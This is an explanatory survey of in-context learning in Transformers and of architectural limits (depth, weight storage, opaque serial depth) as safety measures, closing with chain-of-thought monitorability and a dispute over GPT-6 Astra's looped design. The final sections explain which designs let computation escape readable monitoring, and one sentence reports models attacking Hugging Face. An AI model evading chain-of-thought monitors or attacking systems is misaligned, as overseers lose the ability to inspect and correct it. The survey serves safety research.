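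This construction shows only what a layer can do, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer to see whether it would learn the same weights. They used regression tasks with ten examples each. After they corrected for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that training could not have found a better solution, since a single layer of this kind can't improve on one gradient step.

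The step size is part of the trained weights, which limits how general the procedure is. If the inputs in the example double, to (2, 4) and (4, 8), the first layer raises the weight to 4, the second returns it to 0, and the prediction never settles. The trained layer's error also rose quickly when inputs were larger than in training, as did the error of gradient descent with the same step size.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained networks as mesa-optimizers. The optimizer in these networks arose through training, unlike the one in MesaNet. But a single layer does not compare alternatives, so this is still inner learning without search.

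### Two layers and the induction head

The construction puts each example's input and output in the same token. In ordinary text, a word and the word that follows it are separate tokens, so the network has to link them first. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. The first layer appeared to copy each output into the token of the corresponding input, and the network took about ten times as long to train.

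Language models use a similar two-layer circuit, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its effects with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursleys" takes up several tokens. Suppose for simplicity that the tokens are "Durs" and "leys". In the first layer, an attention head (one of several parallel attention operations) adds to each token a record of the one before it, so "leys" is marked as following "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, a head in the second layer searches for a token with that record, finds "leys" and makes it more likely as the next token.

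The circuit works even on random sequences, so it doesn't depend on stored phrases. It can also make predictions worse. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" than they had been earlier in training.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers during training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed them and never gained much from context.

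In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) instead kept the induction circuit in a trained two-layer model and removed the first layer's direct effect on the output. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. For large models, Olsson and colleagues have mainly correlational evidence, so other circuits may produce much of the improvement there.

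One-layer models fail to learn from context because an attention head finds tokens by their keys, and in the first layer each key depends on only one token. An induction head needs keys that also reflect the previous token. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head blend a token's key with the key before it, which adds one trainable number per head. With this change, one-layer models did learn from context. A minor change to the architecture could therefore remove the protection of a one-layer limit.

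### What a single layer provably cannot do

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on standard one-layer models. They measure size as the number of heads *h*, times the length *m* of the vectors, times the bits of precision *p*. To solve the task on every input of *n* tokens, one layer needs a size that grows at least in proportion to *n*:

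h · m · p = Ω(n)

Two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

The proof imagines two people who share the input. Alice has a list of bits, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, and Bob wants to know the third. They interleave her bits with his symbols, using a question mark for the position he wants and zeros elsewhere, then add a question mark at the end:

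0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

An induction head at the last position finds the earlier question mark and outputs the token after it, which is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, each head's output is a weighted average over all tokens, so Alice can summarize her share of the average in a message of roughly *m·p* bits per head, and Bob can add his own share. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so her message must let him recover any of them. For a list of *k* bits, the message must be at least *k* bits long, so the model's size must grow with the list.

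This theorem doesn't explain why the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues failed on texts of 512 tokens. A layer with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision has a size of about 147,000, far above what the bound requires at that length. The explanation based on keys fits those failures better. The theorem also assumes that each key comes from a single token, so it doesn't apply to models with blended keys.

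Later work confirms that two layers are enough for more general versions of the task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that a two-layer Transformer can predict sequences in which the next symbol depends on any fixed number of previous ones. Earlier constructions with one head per layer needed three layers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) also used two layers, the fewest known to produce all four strategies it studied, two that memorize and two that generalize. One layer also struggles with some other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes a similar size limit for recognizing correctly nested brackets.

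### What more layers add

Extra layers change how well a network learns from its examples. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers to predict outputs from noise-free examples with eight input numbers each, then compared the networks' predictions with those of standard methods.

| Layers | Closest standard method |
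|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

Ordinary least squares finds the weights with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights, which pulls them towards zero. In the two-example problem, it gives *w* = 10/(5 + λ). A penalty of 5 gives a weight of 1, the same as one gradient step, and a penalty of 5/3 gives 1.5, the same as two steps. Stopping gradient descent early therefore resembles ridge regression, which may be why networks of intermediate depth appeared to use ridge regression. The poor fit at one layer also makes sense, because these networks received inputs and outputs in separate tokens and had no earlier layer to combine them.

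Width had a similar effect. The networks' predictions came close to those of ridge regression at a width of 16 for problems with 8 inputs, and at a width of 32 for problems with 16 inputs. The exact method that Akyürek and colleagues built by hand needs a width that grows with the square of the number of inputs, so the trained networks used their width more efficiently.

The researchers also trained a second network to read intermediate results from the first one's activations. It could recover the sum of inputs times outputs (10 in the worked example) at around layer 7 and the final weights at around layer 12. We would expect this order if the first network calculates the weights step by step, although recovering a quantity from its activations doesn't prove that the first network uses it.

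Depth matters less when there are many examples. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses networks that apply the same softmax-free attention layer repeatedly. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. If the inputs vary equally in every direction and there is no noise, the best one-layer network leaves 1/(1 + α) of the original error. With unlimited depth, the fraction left is 1 − α until α reaches 1, and zero from then on. With as many examples as dimensions, one layer leaves half the error and unlimited depth leaves none. With 99 times as many examples as dimensions, one layer leaves 1%.

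The paper gives 1/(1 + α)² for the one-layer case, but that can't be right, because at α = 0.5 one layer would leave 44% of the error, less than the 50% left by unlimited depth. Minimizing the paper's own loss formula gives 1/(1 + α).

A long context can thus make up for missing layers, as long as the inputs have the same statistical pattern in every task. Training then stores that pattern in the weights, so one layer is enough, but the network does badly when the pattern changes. When Bordelon and colleagues varied the pattern from task to task, training produced a general form of gradient descent instead. One layer was then no longer enough even with unlimited examples, and neither a longer context nor a wider network could remove the error caused by too few layers. A depth limit therefore has its largest effect on general learning, which a safety limit would most need to prevent, but it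 makes that learning less accurate without stopping it.

### Gradient descent or a faster method?

Researchers have disagreed about which algorithm deeper networks use. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant they called GD++, which also adjusts the inputs between steps, matched these networks.

The adjustment helps when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 10 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent removes all the error in the first direction in one step. In the second, each step removes only 10% of the remaining error, so cutting it to a tenth takes 22 steps. GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. One adjustment of moderate strength would reduce the totals from 10 and 1 to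 2.5 and about 0.9, after which a single step size works reasonably well for both.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued instead that Transformers learn something close to Newton's method. In the two-example problem, this method estimates 1/5, the number that gives the right weight when multiplied by 10. It improves its estimate *M* with the update *M*′ = 2*M* − 5*M*². Each update squares the relative error, while each gradient step only halves it. If both methods start from a weight of 1, they compare as follows.

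| Further updates | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent would need seven updates to reach 1.992.

Fu and colleagues trained a standard Transformer, with softmax, and read out a prediction after each layer. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton updates, and some made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The network also did well on problems with very uneven inputs, where plain gradient descent is slow. They proved that a Transformer can perform *k* Newton updates with *k* layers plus a fixed number of extra ones. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two layers of attention without softmax can perform one Newton update for inverting a matrix.

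These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent in deep networks, but predictions similar to an algorithm's don't prove that a network uses that algorithm. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) therefore read the algorithm directly from the weights. They trained networks without softmax to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression, then removed unneeded heads and simplified the weights. This left a two-line update rule that reproduced the network's activations almost exactly.

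For problems with a single output, the network's rule was the same as GD++. Lutz and colleagues also proved that it converges about as fast as Newton's method. They object to calling it gradient descent because the network never stores a weight to optimize and only transforms its data. Fu and colleagues had already noted that a variant of gradient descent can converge equally fast. So for these simplified networks, the two sides were largely using different names for the same calculation.

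Lutz and colleagues found the same rule when they restricted the attention layers to about a quarter of their usual width. The narrower network worked with random summaries of its data. In theory, it needs about four times as many steps to make the same progress, so reducing width slows this kind of learning but doesn't prevent it.

It is still unclear whether training leads standard Transformers and language models to use gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes the question of whether training leads to gradient descent as unresolved. It presents a small network that calculates the exact answer by using a normalization step to divide, but at least one of the trained networks in the paper may not have divided this way. There may be no single answer, because the outcome also depends partly on chance. In *Invariant Learning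 Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found that when several circuits could solve a task from context, the network's random starting weights determined which one developed.

For a designer setting a depth limit, the algorithm's speed matters more than which algorithm it is. A designer who assumed one gradient step per layer would greatly underestimate how much a network could learn within that limit.

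### Depth as a limit

To prevent induction heads by limiting depth, a designer would have to allow only one attention layer. Olsson and colleagues noted in 2022 that frontier language models often had hundreds of layers. No useful language model comes close to a one-layer limit, so a realistic depth limit can't remove the means of simple inner learning.

Even limiting a network to one layer would not reliably prevent inner learning. Blended keys let one layer do what otherwise takes two, and a prompt that puts each input and output into one token makes the first layer unnecessary. Someone could also run the same layer more than once. When von Oswald and colleagues did this with their trained one-layer network and reduced its step size by a quarter, its error kept falling as it would under repeated gradient descent. Looped language models repeat layers by design, and recurrent networks repeat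 a layer with every input, which is how the slot-machine network of Wang and colleagues learned with only one layer.

Depth does limit how much a network can work out before it produces an output. In a chain of lookups, for example, the network finds what followed one token, then what followed that result, and so on. Sanford and colleagues cite a result that the number of layers needed grows at least logarithmically with the chain's length, if a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true. But a language model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate results. A depth limit is therefore more useful for restricting reasoning that the model doesn't write out, which is the purpose of serial depth as a policy measure, than for preventing a model from learning during use.

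## Weight storage: when a smaller network learns more from context

A smaller network has less room to store answers, so limiting the number of weights can encourage the learning from context that a designer wants to prevent. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument about search in 2019, without experiments. Gibson and colleagues have since studied when small Transformers store their training tasks and when they learn from context instead.

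### Four ways to predict the next state

The tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a ten-by-ten table of probabilities described it. The researchers drew *K* tables at random and kept them fixed throughout training. For each training sequence, they picked one of these chains and trained a two-layer Transformer to predict every next state. The input did not identify the chain. They also tested the network on sequences from new chains.

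The network's predictions almost always came close to one of four strategies, which Gibson and colleagues call phases.

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | Predicts each state at its frequency so far | Counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Memorizing | Identifies the chain from state frequencies, then applies its stored table | Identifies the chain from transitions, then applies its stored table |

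Suppose the current state has occurred 20 times, and state 7 came next 8 of those times. The better generalizing strategy estimates the probability of state 7 as (8 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.30, where the added 1 and 10 keep the estimate from being extreme when there is little data. The better memorizing strategy uses the whole sequence to identify the chain, then returns the stored probability, which might be 0.42. Both memorizing strategies are forms of task identification, because the network must read part of the sequence before choosing a table.

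Memorizing needs much less data than counting if the chain is familiar. With 128 chains, an ideal version of the better memorizing strategy neared its best accuracy after about 100 states, while ideal counting needed about 10,000 to perform comparably.

The two strategies that use transitions rely on different circuits. Counting uses an induction head. To memorize, the network encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages these codes into a single "task vector", and passes the vector to a feedforward layer, which processes each position separately and produces the stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with one from another chain, the network predicted from that chain's table.

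### A race between circuits, then a storage limit

Every network began by predicting from state frequencies alone. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorized them, while those trained on more abruptly learned to count transitions, which also works on new chains.

This lower threshold has little to do with storage. Each table contains 90 free numbers, because the ten probabilities leading out of a state must add up to one, so 94 tables contain 8,460 of them. The network had about 91,000 weights, by a rough count from the published settings.

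Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to competition between a memorizing circuit and a counting circuit. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two circuits' predictions. Training gives more weight to whichever circuit currently predicts better, which leaves the other with less of the learning signal. A small early advantage can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. Adding chains slows memorization but hardly changes how long the counting circuit takes to form, so above some number of chains the counting circuit dominates.

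The researchers tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit developed. Slowing the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, although the architecture stayed the same. Speeding up memorization, by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, raised the threshold about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed the counting circuit early, and the others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps.

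Above 94 chains, general learning appeared but did not always last. Storing the tables can lower the training loss further, so with enough training the network switched from counting to memorizing. The time before the switch rose steeply with the number of chains, *K*, roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − *K*)². At about 7,000 chains the delay would become infinite, so the network would keep counting.

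A separate estimate puts this upper threshold near 5,000. Beyond about 256 chains, the network could memorize only some of them, and the memorized share fell along a line that would reach zero near that threshold. Both figures are extrapolations, because a network whose loss is still slowly falling might memorize more later. Both are plausible storage limits, since 7,000 tables contain 630,000 numbers, about seven for every weight in the network.

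To find out what sets the upper threshold, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model containing only the parts needed for memorization. The threshold, the number of chains at which memorizing stopped being worthwhile, grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100 numbers. Removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the vector into probabilities cut the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs of states made almost no difference. Retrieving the right table was therefore harder for the model than recognizing the chain. The researchers did not repeat the test on smaller versions of the full Transformer, so they have better evidence for the race than for the storage limit.

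### Why general learning fades

The loss of general learning during long training was already known. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports on networks trained to label images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each input contained eight labelled images and one unlabelled query. Each character's label stayed the same throughout training, and the context always included examples of the query's character, so a network could either find the label in the context or remember it from training.

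Singh and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. They tested in-context learning by randomly relabelling the characters as 0 or 1, and in-weights learning by leaving the query's character out of the context. In-context accuracy rose and later fell, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the change. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

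Using more characters slowed the decline. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop it, but left little or no in-weights learning. Penalizing the weights of the feedforward layers or the image encoder reduced the decline, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. Earlier research had located stored associations mainly in feedforward layers, so these results suggest that such associations were displacing in-context learning.

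Later papers explain why the general solution comes first. According to Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, training begins with a preference for simple solutions and gradually shifts towards accurate ones. They express the preference for memorizing as

log(odds of memorizing) = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC

Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much memorizing lowers the training loss, and Δ*C* is how much more complex it is than generalizing. The constants α and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks, as does a third constant inside Δ*C*. When *N* is small, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Memorization takes over once the two terms are equal, at

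N* = (ΔC / (γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the table of answers more complex, which raises Δ*C*. With α = 0.5, for example, doubling Δ*C* makes general learning last four times as long. The formula closely matched Transformers' predictions on three kinds of task, including under conditions not used to fit it. It also implies that general learning could last indefinitely if there are so many tasks that memorizing them brings almost no gain.

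This fading can happen without competition between circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* reports the same sequence in kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and can't form new circuits. These models learn simple parts of a function before complicated ones, and for regression tasks the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one.

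The simple parts depend only on the average and spread of the training tasks, while the complicated parts depend on finer details that distinguish the particular set of tasks. When the researchers removed some of those details from a Transformer's training tasks without changing the number of tasks, the Transformer memorized much later. The number of tasks alone is therefore not enough for a designer to predict whether a network will memorize.

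In Transformers, part of the inner learner can remain after weight storage takes over. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, repeated the character experiment with a two-layer, attention-only network. After in-context learning faded, the network relied on the labels it had stored, but it could give the right label only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. If the context had the two labels swapped, the network still gave the label from training.

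This hybrid strategy used the same second-layer heads as the earlier in-context learner. Only the first layer had changed, and its heads now attended to their own position instead of the previous one. When the researchers combined the final second layer with first layers saved earlier in training, in-context learning returned. Half of the circuit remains after the network memorizes, so further training on varied tasks might restore the rest quickly.

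Musat and colleagues found a similarly small difference between the two strategies. Most of the learning in their two-layer network happened along four directions in weight space, three for reading the context and one for stored associations. Training only those four produced similar competition between the strategies.

### Which weights to cut

Experiments on network size give different results depending on which part of the network they enlarge. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the image encoder, which processes each picture before the Transformer receives it.

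| Part made larger | Effect | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layers | More memorization | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Image encoder, from 64 to 512 dimensions | In-context learning nearly disappeared and in-weights learning improved | Chen and colleagues |
| Vectors passed between layers | In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly | Singh and colleagues, 2023 |
| Number of layers | No consistent effect | Singh and colleagues, 2023 |
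| Number of layers, from 4 to 12 | More in-context and less in-weights learning | Chen and colleagues |

The first two rows fit the storage argument. Feedforward layers hold associations, and a better image encoder makes it easier to recognize a character without looking at the examples. The third row goes against the simple rule that smaller networks learn more from context. All the layers read from and write to the same vectors, so widening those vectors may leave more room for both strategies. A designer who wants a network to memorize would therefore enlarge the feedforward layers and might keep the vectors between layers narrow. Shrinking every part of the network at once could push it towards either strategy.

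### Looped and depth-grown models

Reusing layers is another way to reduce storage, without necessarily reducing the number of layers a network applies. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of reaching the same depth. A dense model has separate weights for every layer. A looped model applies one block of layers several times. A depth-grown model begins with a few layers and repeatedly copies a block of them during training, and the copies then train independently.

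Their largest language models all applied 36 layers, used the same amount of computation to produce an output, and trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The dense model had about 3 billion parameters. The looped model applied eight of its 28 layers twice, so it had only about 2.45 billion parameters. The third model grew from four layers to 36.

The looped and grown models both predicted early tokens worse than the dense model but improved more as they read further. This measure can be misleading, because a model whose loss falls from 3.2 to 2.6 improves more than one whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5, even though it is worse at both points. The looped model's loss was likewise still higher than the dense model's at the end of the text. The grown model caught up with the dense model after about 1,000 tokens and then did better, which is more convincing evidence that it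 made better use of context.

On mathematical word problems, the looped model did better than the dense one. When each prompt contained eight worked examples, the looped model's lead almost vanished, while the grown model's lead widened to about 7%. On nine general benchmarks, the looped model averaged 60.5%, the dense one 61.3% and the grown one 62.9%. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

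A separate experiment used Omniglot characters and much smaller networks, with four random seeds for each design. As in the work by Singh and colleagues, the networks could solve the training task either from context or from memory. After up to 40 million steps, both the looped and the grown networks had kept more in-context learning and had less in-weights learning than a 12-layer dense network.

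The number of weights can't fully explain this result. By the end of training, the grown network had 12 independent layers, like the dense one, yet its scores on both tests resembled those of the four-layer network it had grown from. The looped network, which applied four layers three times, kept about as much in-context learning as the grown network but had much less in-weights learning. The four-layer network had the same number of separate layers as the looped one but scored like the grown one, so repeating layers seems to weaken storage beyond the effect of having fewer weights.

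Copying may also preserve the circuits for inner learning. In the large grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Disabling a large enough share of the induction heads reduced the looped and grown models' use of context more than the dense model's.

These experiments conflict with those of Chen and colleagues on the effect of depth. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 12 layers favoured in-context learning more than four layers did, whereas Kapl and colleagues' grown network resembled its four-layer starting point and kept more in-context learning than the 12-layer dense network. Training length may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues analysed checkpoints only up to 100,000 steps. The evidence that sharing layers has an effect is better than the evidence that depth alone does.

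### Enough room to learn, but not to memorize

Kirsch and colleagues found that Transformers had to reach a certain size before they could learn new tasks from context. This is compatible with smaller networks learning more from context, because a table of answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure takes about the same space however many tasks there are.

Suppose a procedure for learning Markov chains takes 10,000 weights and storing one chain takes 90. Storing fifty chains then takes 4,500 weights, and storing a thousand takes 90,000.

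| Weights available | With 50 chains | With 1,000 chains |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Room for either | Room for either |
| 50,000 | Room for either | Room for the procedure only |
| 5,000 | Room for the table only | Room for neither |

With a thousand chains, cutting the network from 200,000 weights to 50,000 leaves too few to store the table of chains but enough to learn from context. Cutting it to 5,000 leaves too few for either. With only 50 chains, the 5,000-weight network can memorize the table but can't learn from context. Real networks can also store part of a table, so the boundaries between these cases would be less sharp.

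Kirsch and colleagues used thousands to millions of tasks, too many for even their larger networks to memorize practically. Their procedure also had to classify images with scrambled pixels, which probably takes more room in the weights than counting transitions between ten states. Making the network larger gave it room for this procedure but did not make memorizing every answer realistic. In the experiments of Gibson and colleagues, networks that had first learned to count transitions later switched to memorizing the chains when their weights had room for enough of them.

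Gibson and colleagues also show why a general procedure needs a minimum capacity. Their smaller model had no induction heads, yet it learned to generalize when it trained on enough chains and its task vector had at least about 100 numbers, one for each entry in a transition table. A shorter vector couldn't carry enough information about an unfamiliar chain. With few chains, the model memorized even when the vector was long enough. Removing induction heads therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will only memorize.

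A developer who compresses a model, whether for safety or to save money, could push it towards either memorizing its training tasks or learning from context. Which one depends on which parts shrink, how many tasks the training data contains and how much capacity the learning procedure needs. For language models, the number of separate tasks isn't well defined, so the developer would have to test the compressed model on new tasks to find out.

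### Training a network to memorize

These results suggest the opposite approach, which is to give the network ample storage, train it for a long time on a small set of tasks, and avoid strong penalties on large weights. Such a network would treat a new task as one of the old ones, or as a mixture of several, and would have no general procedure for learning anything else. None of these experiments tests memorization as a safety measure, but it has some advantages. The set of stored behaviours is limited, so a developer could try to test them all. On familiar tasks, a memorizing network can also be accurate from less data.

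Memorization prevents a network from learning new behaviour, but the input would still determine which stored behaviour the network applies. In the experiment with swapped task vectors, changing the identified task changed the predictions completely. If training had included both cautious and careless behaviour, an input that resembled the careless examples could bring out the careless behaviour.

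Good memory does not prove that a network has lost in-context learning. The two abilities compete in standard networks, but a different architecture can support both. Chen and colleagues built a network that encodes the examples and the query separately, then combines them to produce an answer. It did well on both the in-context and the in-weights tests, across training conditions in which ordinary Transformers usually did well on only one.

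How much performance a system loses depends on how varied its work is. A network that sorts forms might lose little if the forms never change. A general assistant would probably lose more, because it constantly receives instructions and examples that weren't in its training data, and memorizing networks did badly on new chains in the Markov-chain experiments.

Ordinary text also makes memorization hard to enforce. It contains a huge number of words and topics, a few common and most rare. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that a large number of classes and moderately uneven frequencies both delay the loss of in-context learning. A network can store the common cases while still learning the rare ones from context. To remove the incentive to learn from context, a designer would have to narrow the training data, which would produce something like the narrow AI services that Hubinger and colleagues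 suggested.

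## Capping computation that cannot be read: serial depth and GPT-6 Astra

A general assistant has to learn from its context to be useful, so a developer might try to make that learning visible instead of preventing it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models have to think out loud on hard tasks. In a Transformer, information flows from lower layers to higher ones and can return to the lower layers only through the text the model writes. A calculation with more sequential steps than one pass through the layers allows must therefore go through the text.

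### Counting the steps between readable points

Three Google DeepMind researchers, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable point and the next. To measure it, they break a network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count how many must happen one after another. They don't count layers, which would be simpler, because it isn't always clear what counts as a layer and some layers do more computation than others.

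The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, counting only circuits that aren't vastly larger than the network. Without that limit, a giant table of answers to every possible input would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds, each based on a known circuit.

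The paper's small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply the activation function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, apply the activation function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |

The total serial depth is 9. Adding four numbers takes two rounds because both pairs can be added at the same time. Serial depth grows slowly with width. If the hidden layers had 1,024 units instead of four, the network would have about a million weights instead of 24, but each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the depth would rise only from 9 to 25.

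When tokens are the readable points, the bound for Google's Gemma 3 language models is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Both figures assume the longest context the model supports, but doubling the context adds only 8 steps to the smaller model's bound and 20 to the larger's.

Serial depth grows much faster in other designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the width of the activations, and *K* the number of reasoning steps that a model takes in activations instead of text. The last column uses 26 layers, 32,768 tokens, a width of 2,048 and 1,000 such steps. It leaves out constant factors, so the comparison is only rough.

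| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L · (log T + log D) | 676 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D | About 361,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in activations | K · L · (log T + log D) | 676,000 |
| Any model with unreadable persistent memory | No bound | – |

The last design has no bound on serial depth because the model can read an item from memory, work on it further and write it back any number of times. Memory that people can read does not add to this depth.

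### What counts as readable?

The result depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. Their suggestions include testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they see at a point, and considering what training optimized that point to do.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, first published a more specific rule in September 2026, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues). Under this rule, an output counts as readable only if its meaning comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate human text and other media. An output doesn't count if designers add new symbols with no human meaning, blend several tokens into one, turn tokens into a code for the model's activations, or train the model by sending gradients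 back through the tokens.

The measure allows ordinary reinforcement learning and still counts the text as readable even if that training leaves it garbled. This is odd for a measure of readability, but it means that anyone who knows the design, the training plan and how the model will run can calculate its depth before training begins, while there is still time to choose a different design.

Redwood's version also counts operations differently, treating any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step. Of Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers, 22 look back over only 512 tokens and have a depth of 73 each, while the other four cover the whole context and have a depth of 79. Producing the output adds 32:

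22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half the earlier figure of 4,490 for the same model, so whether a cap of 3,000 would allow the model depends on which set of rules is used. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

Processing tokens one at a time doesn't necessarily make a model deep. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs takes ten rounds, and serial depth is defined by the shorter method. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba has a similar shortcut, so its depth is only moderately greater than that of a comparable Transformer. The much faster growth in the table applies to recurrent networks that lack one, such as LSTMs.

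The choice of which points count as readable makes an especially large difference for DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma's serial depth with that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which has a depth of 21,235.

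| What counts as readable | DiffusionGemma's depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the finished text | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| Also what passes between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The larger figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions. To see whether people could read the vectors, Engels and colleagues limited the information in each one to its eight most likely tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. The tokens the model gave substantial probability were mostly guesses at the final text, and monitors could tell about as much from its output as from Gemma 4's.

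Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as deep because pretraining didn't give the vectors a clear human meaning. They also expect methods for interpreting such vectors to work less well in larger models. The experiments support the lower figure for this model, but a developer can run them only after training. Engels and colleagues also warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make a similar model's vectors much harder to read. Redwood's rule is therefore the safer basis for a limit that a developer has to set before training.

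### The dispute over Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) includes reactions from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank. Adler said that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Wildeford noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

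Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

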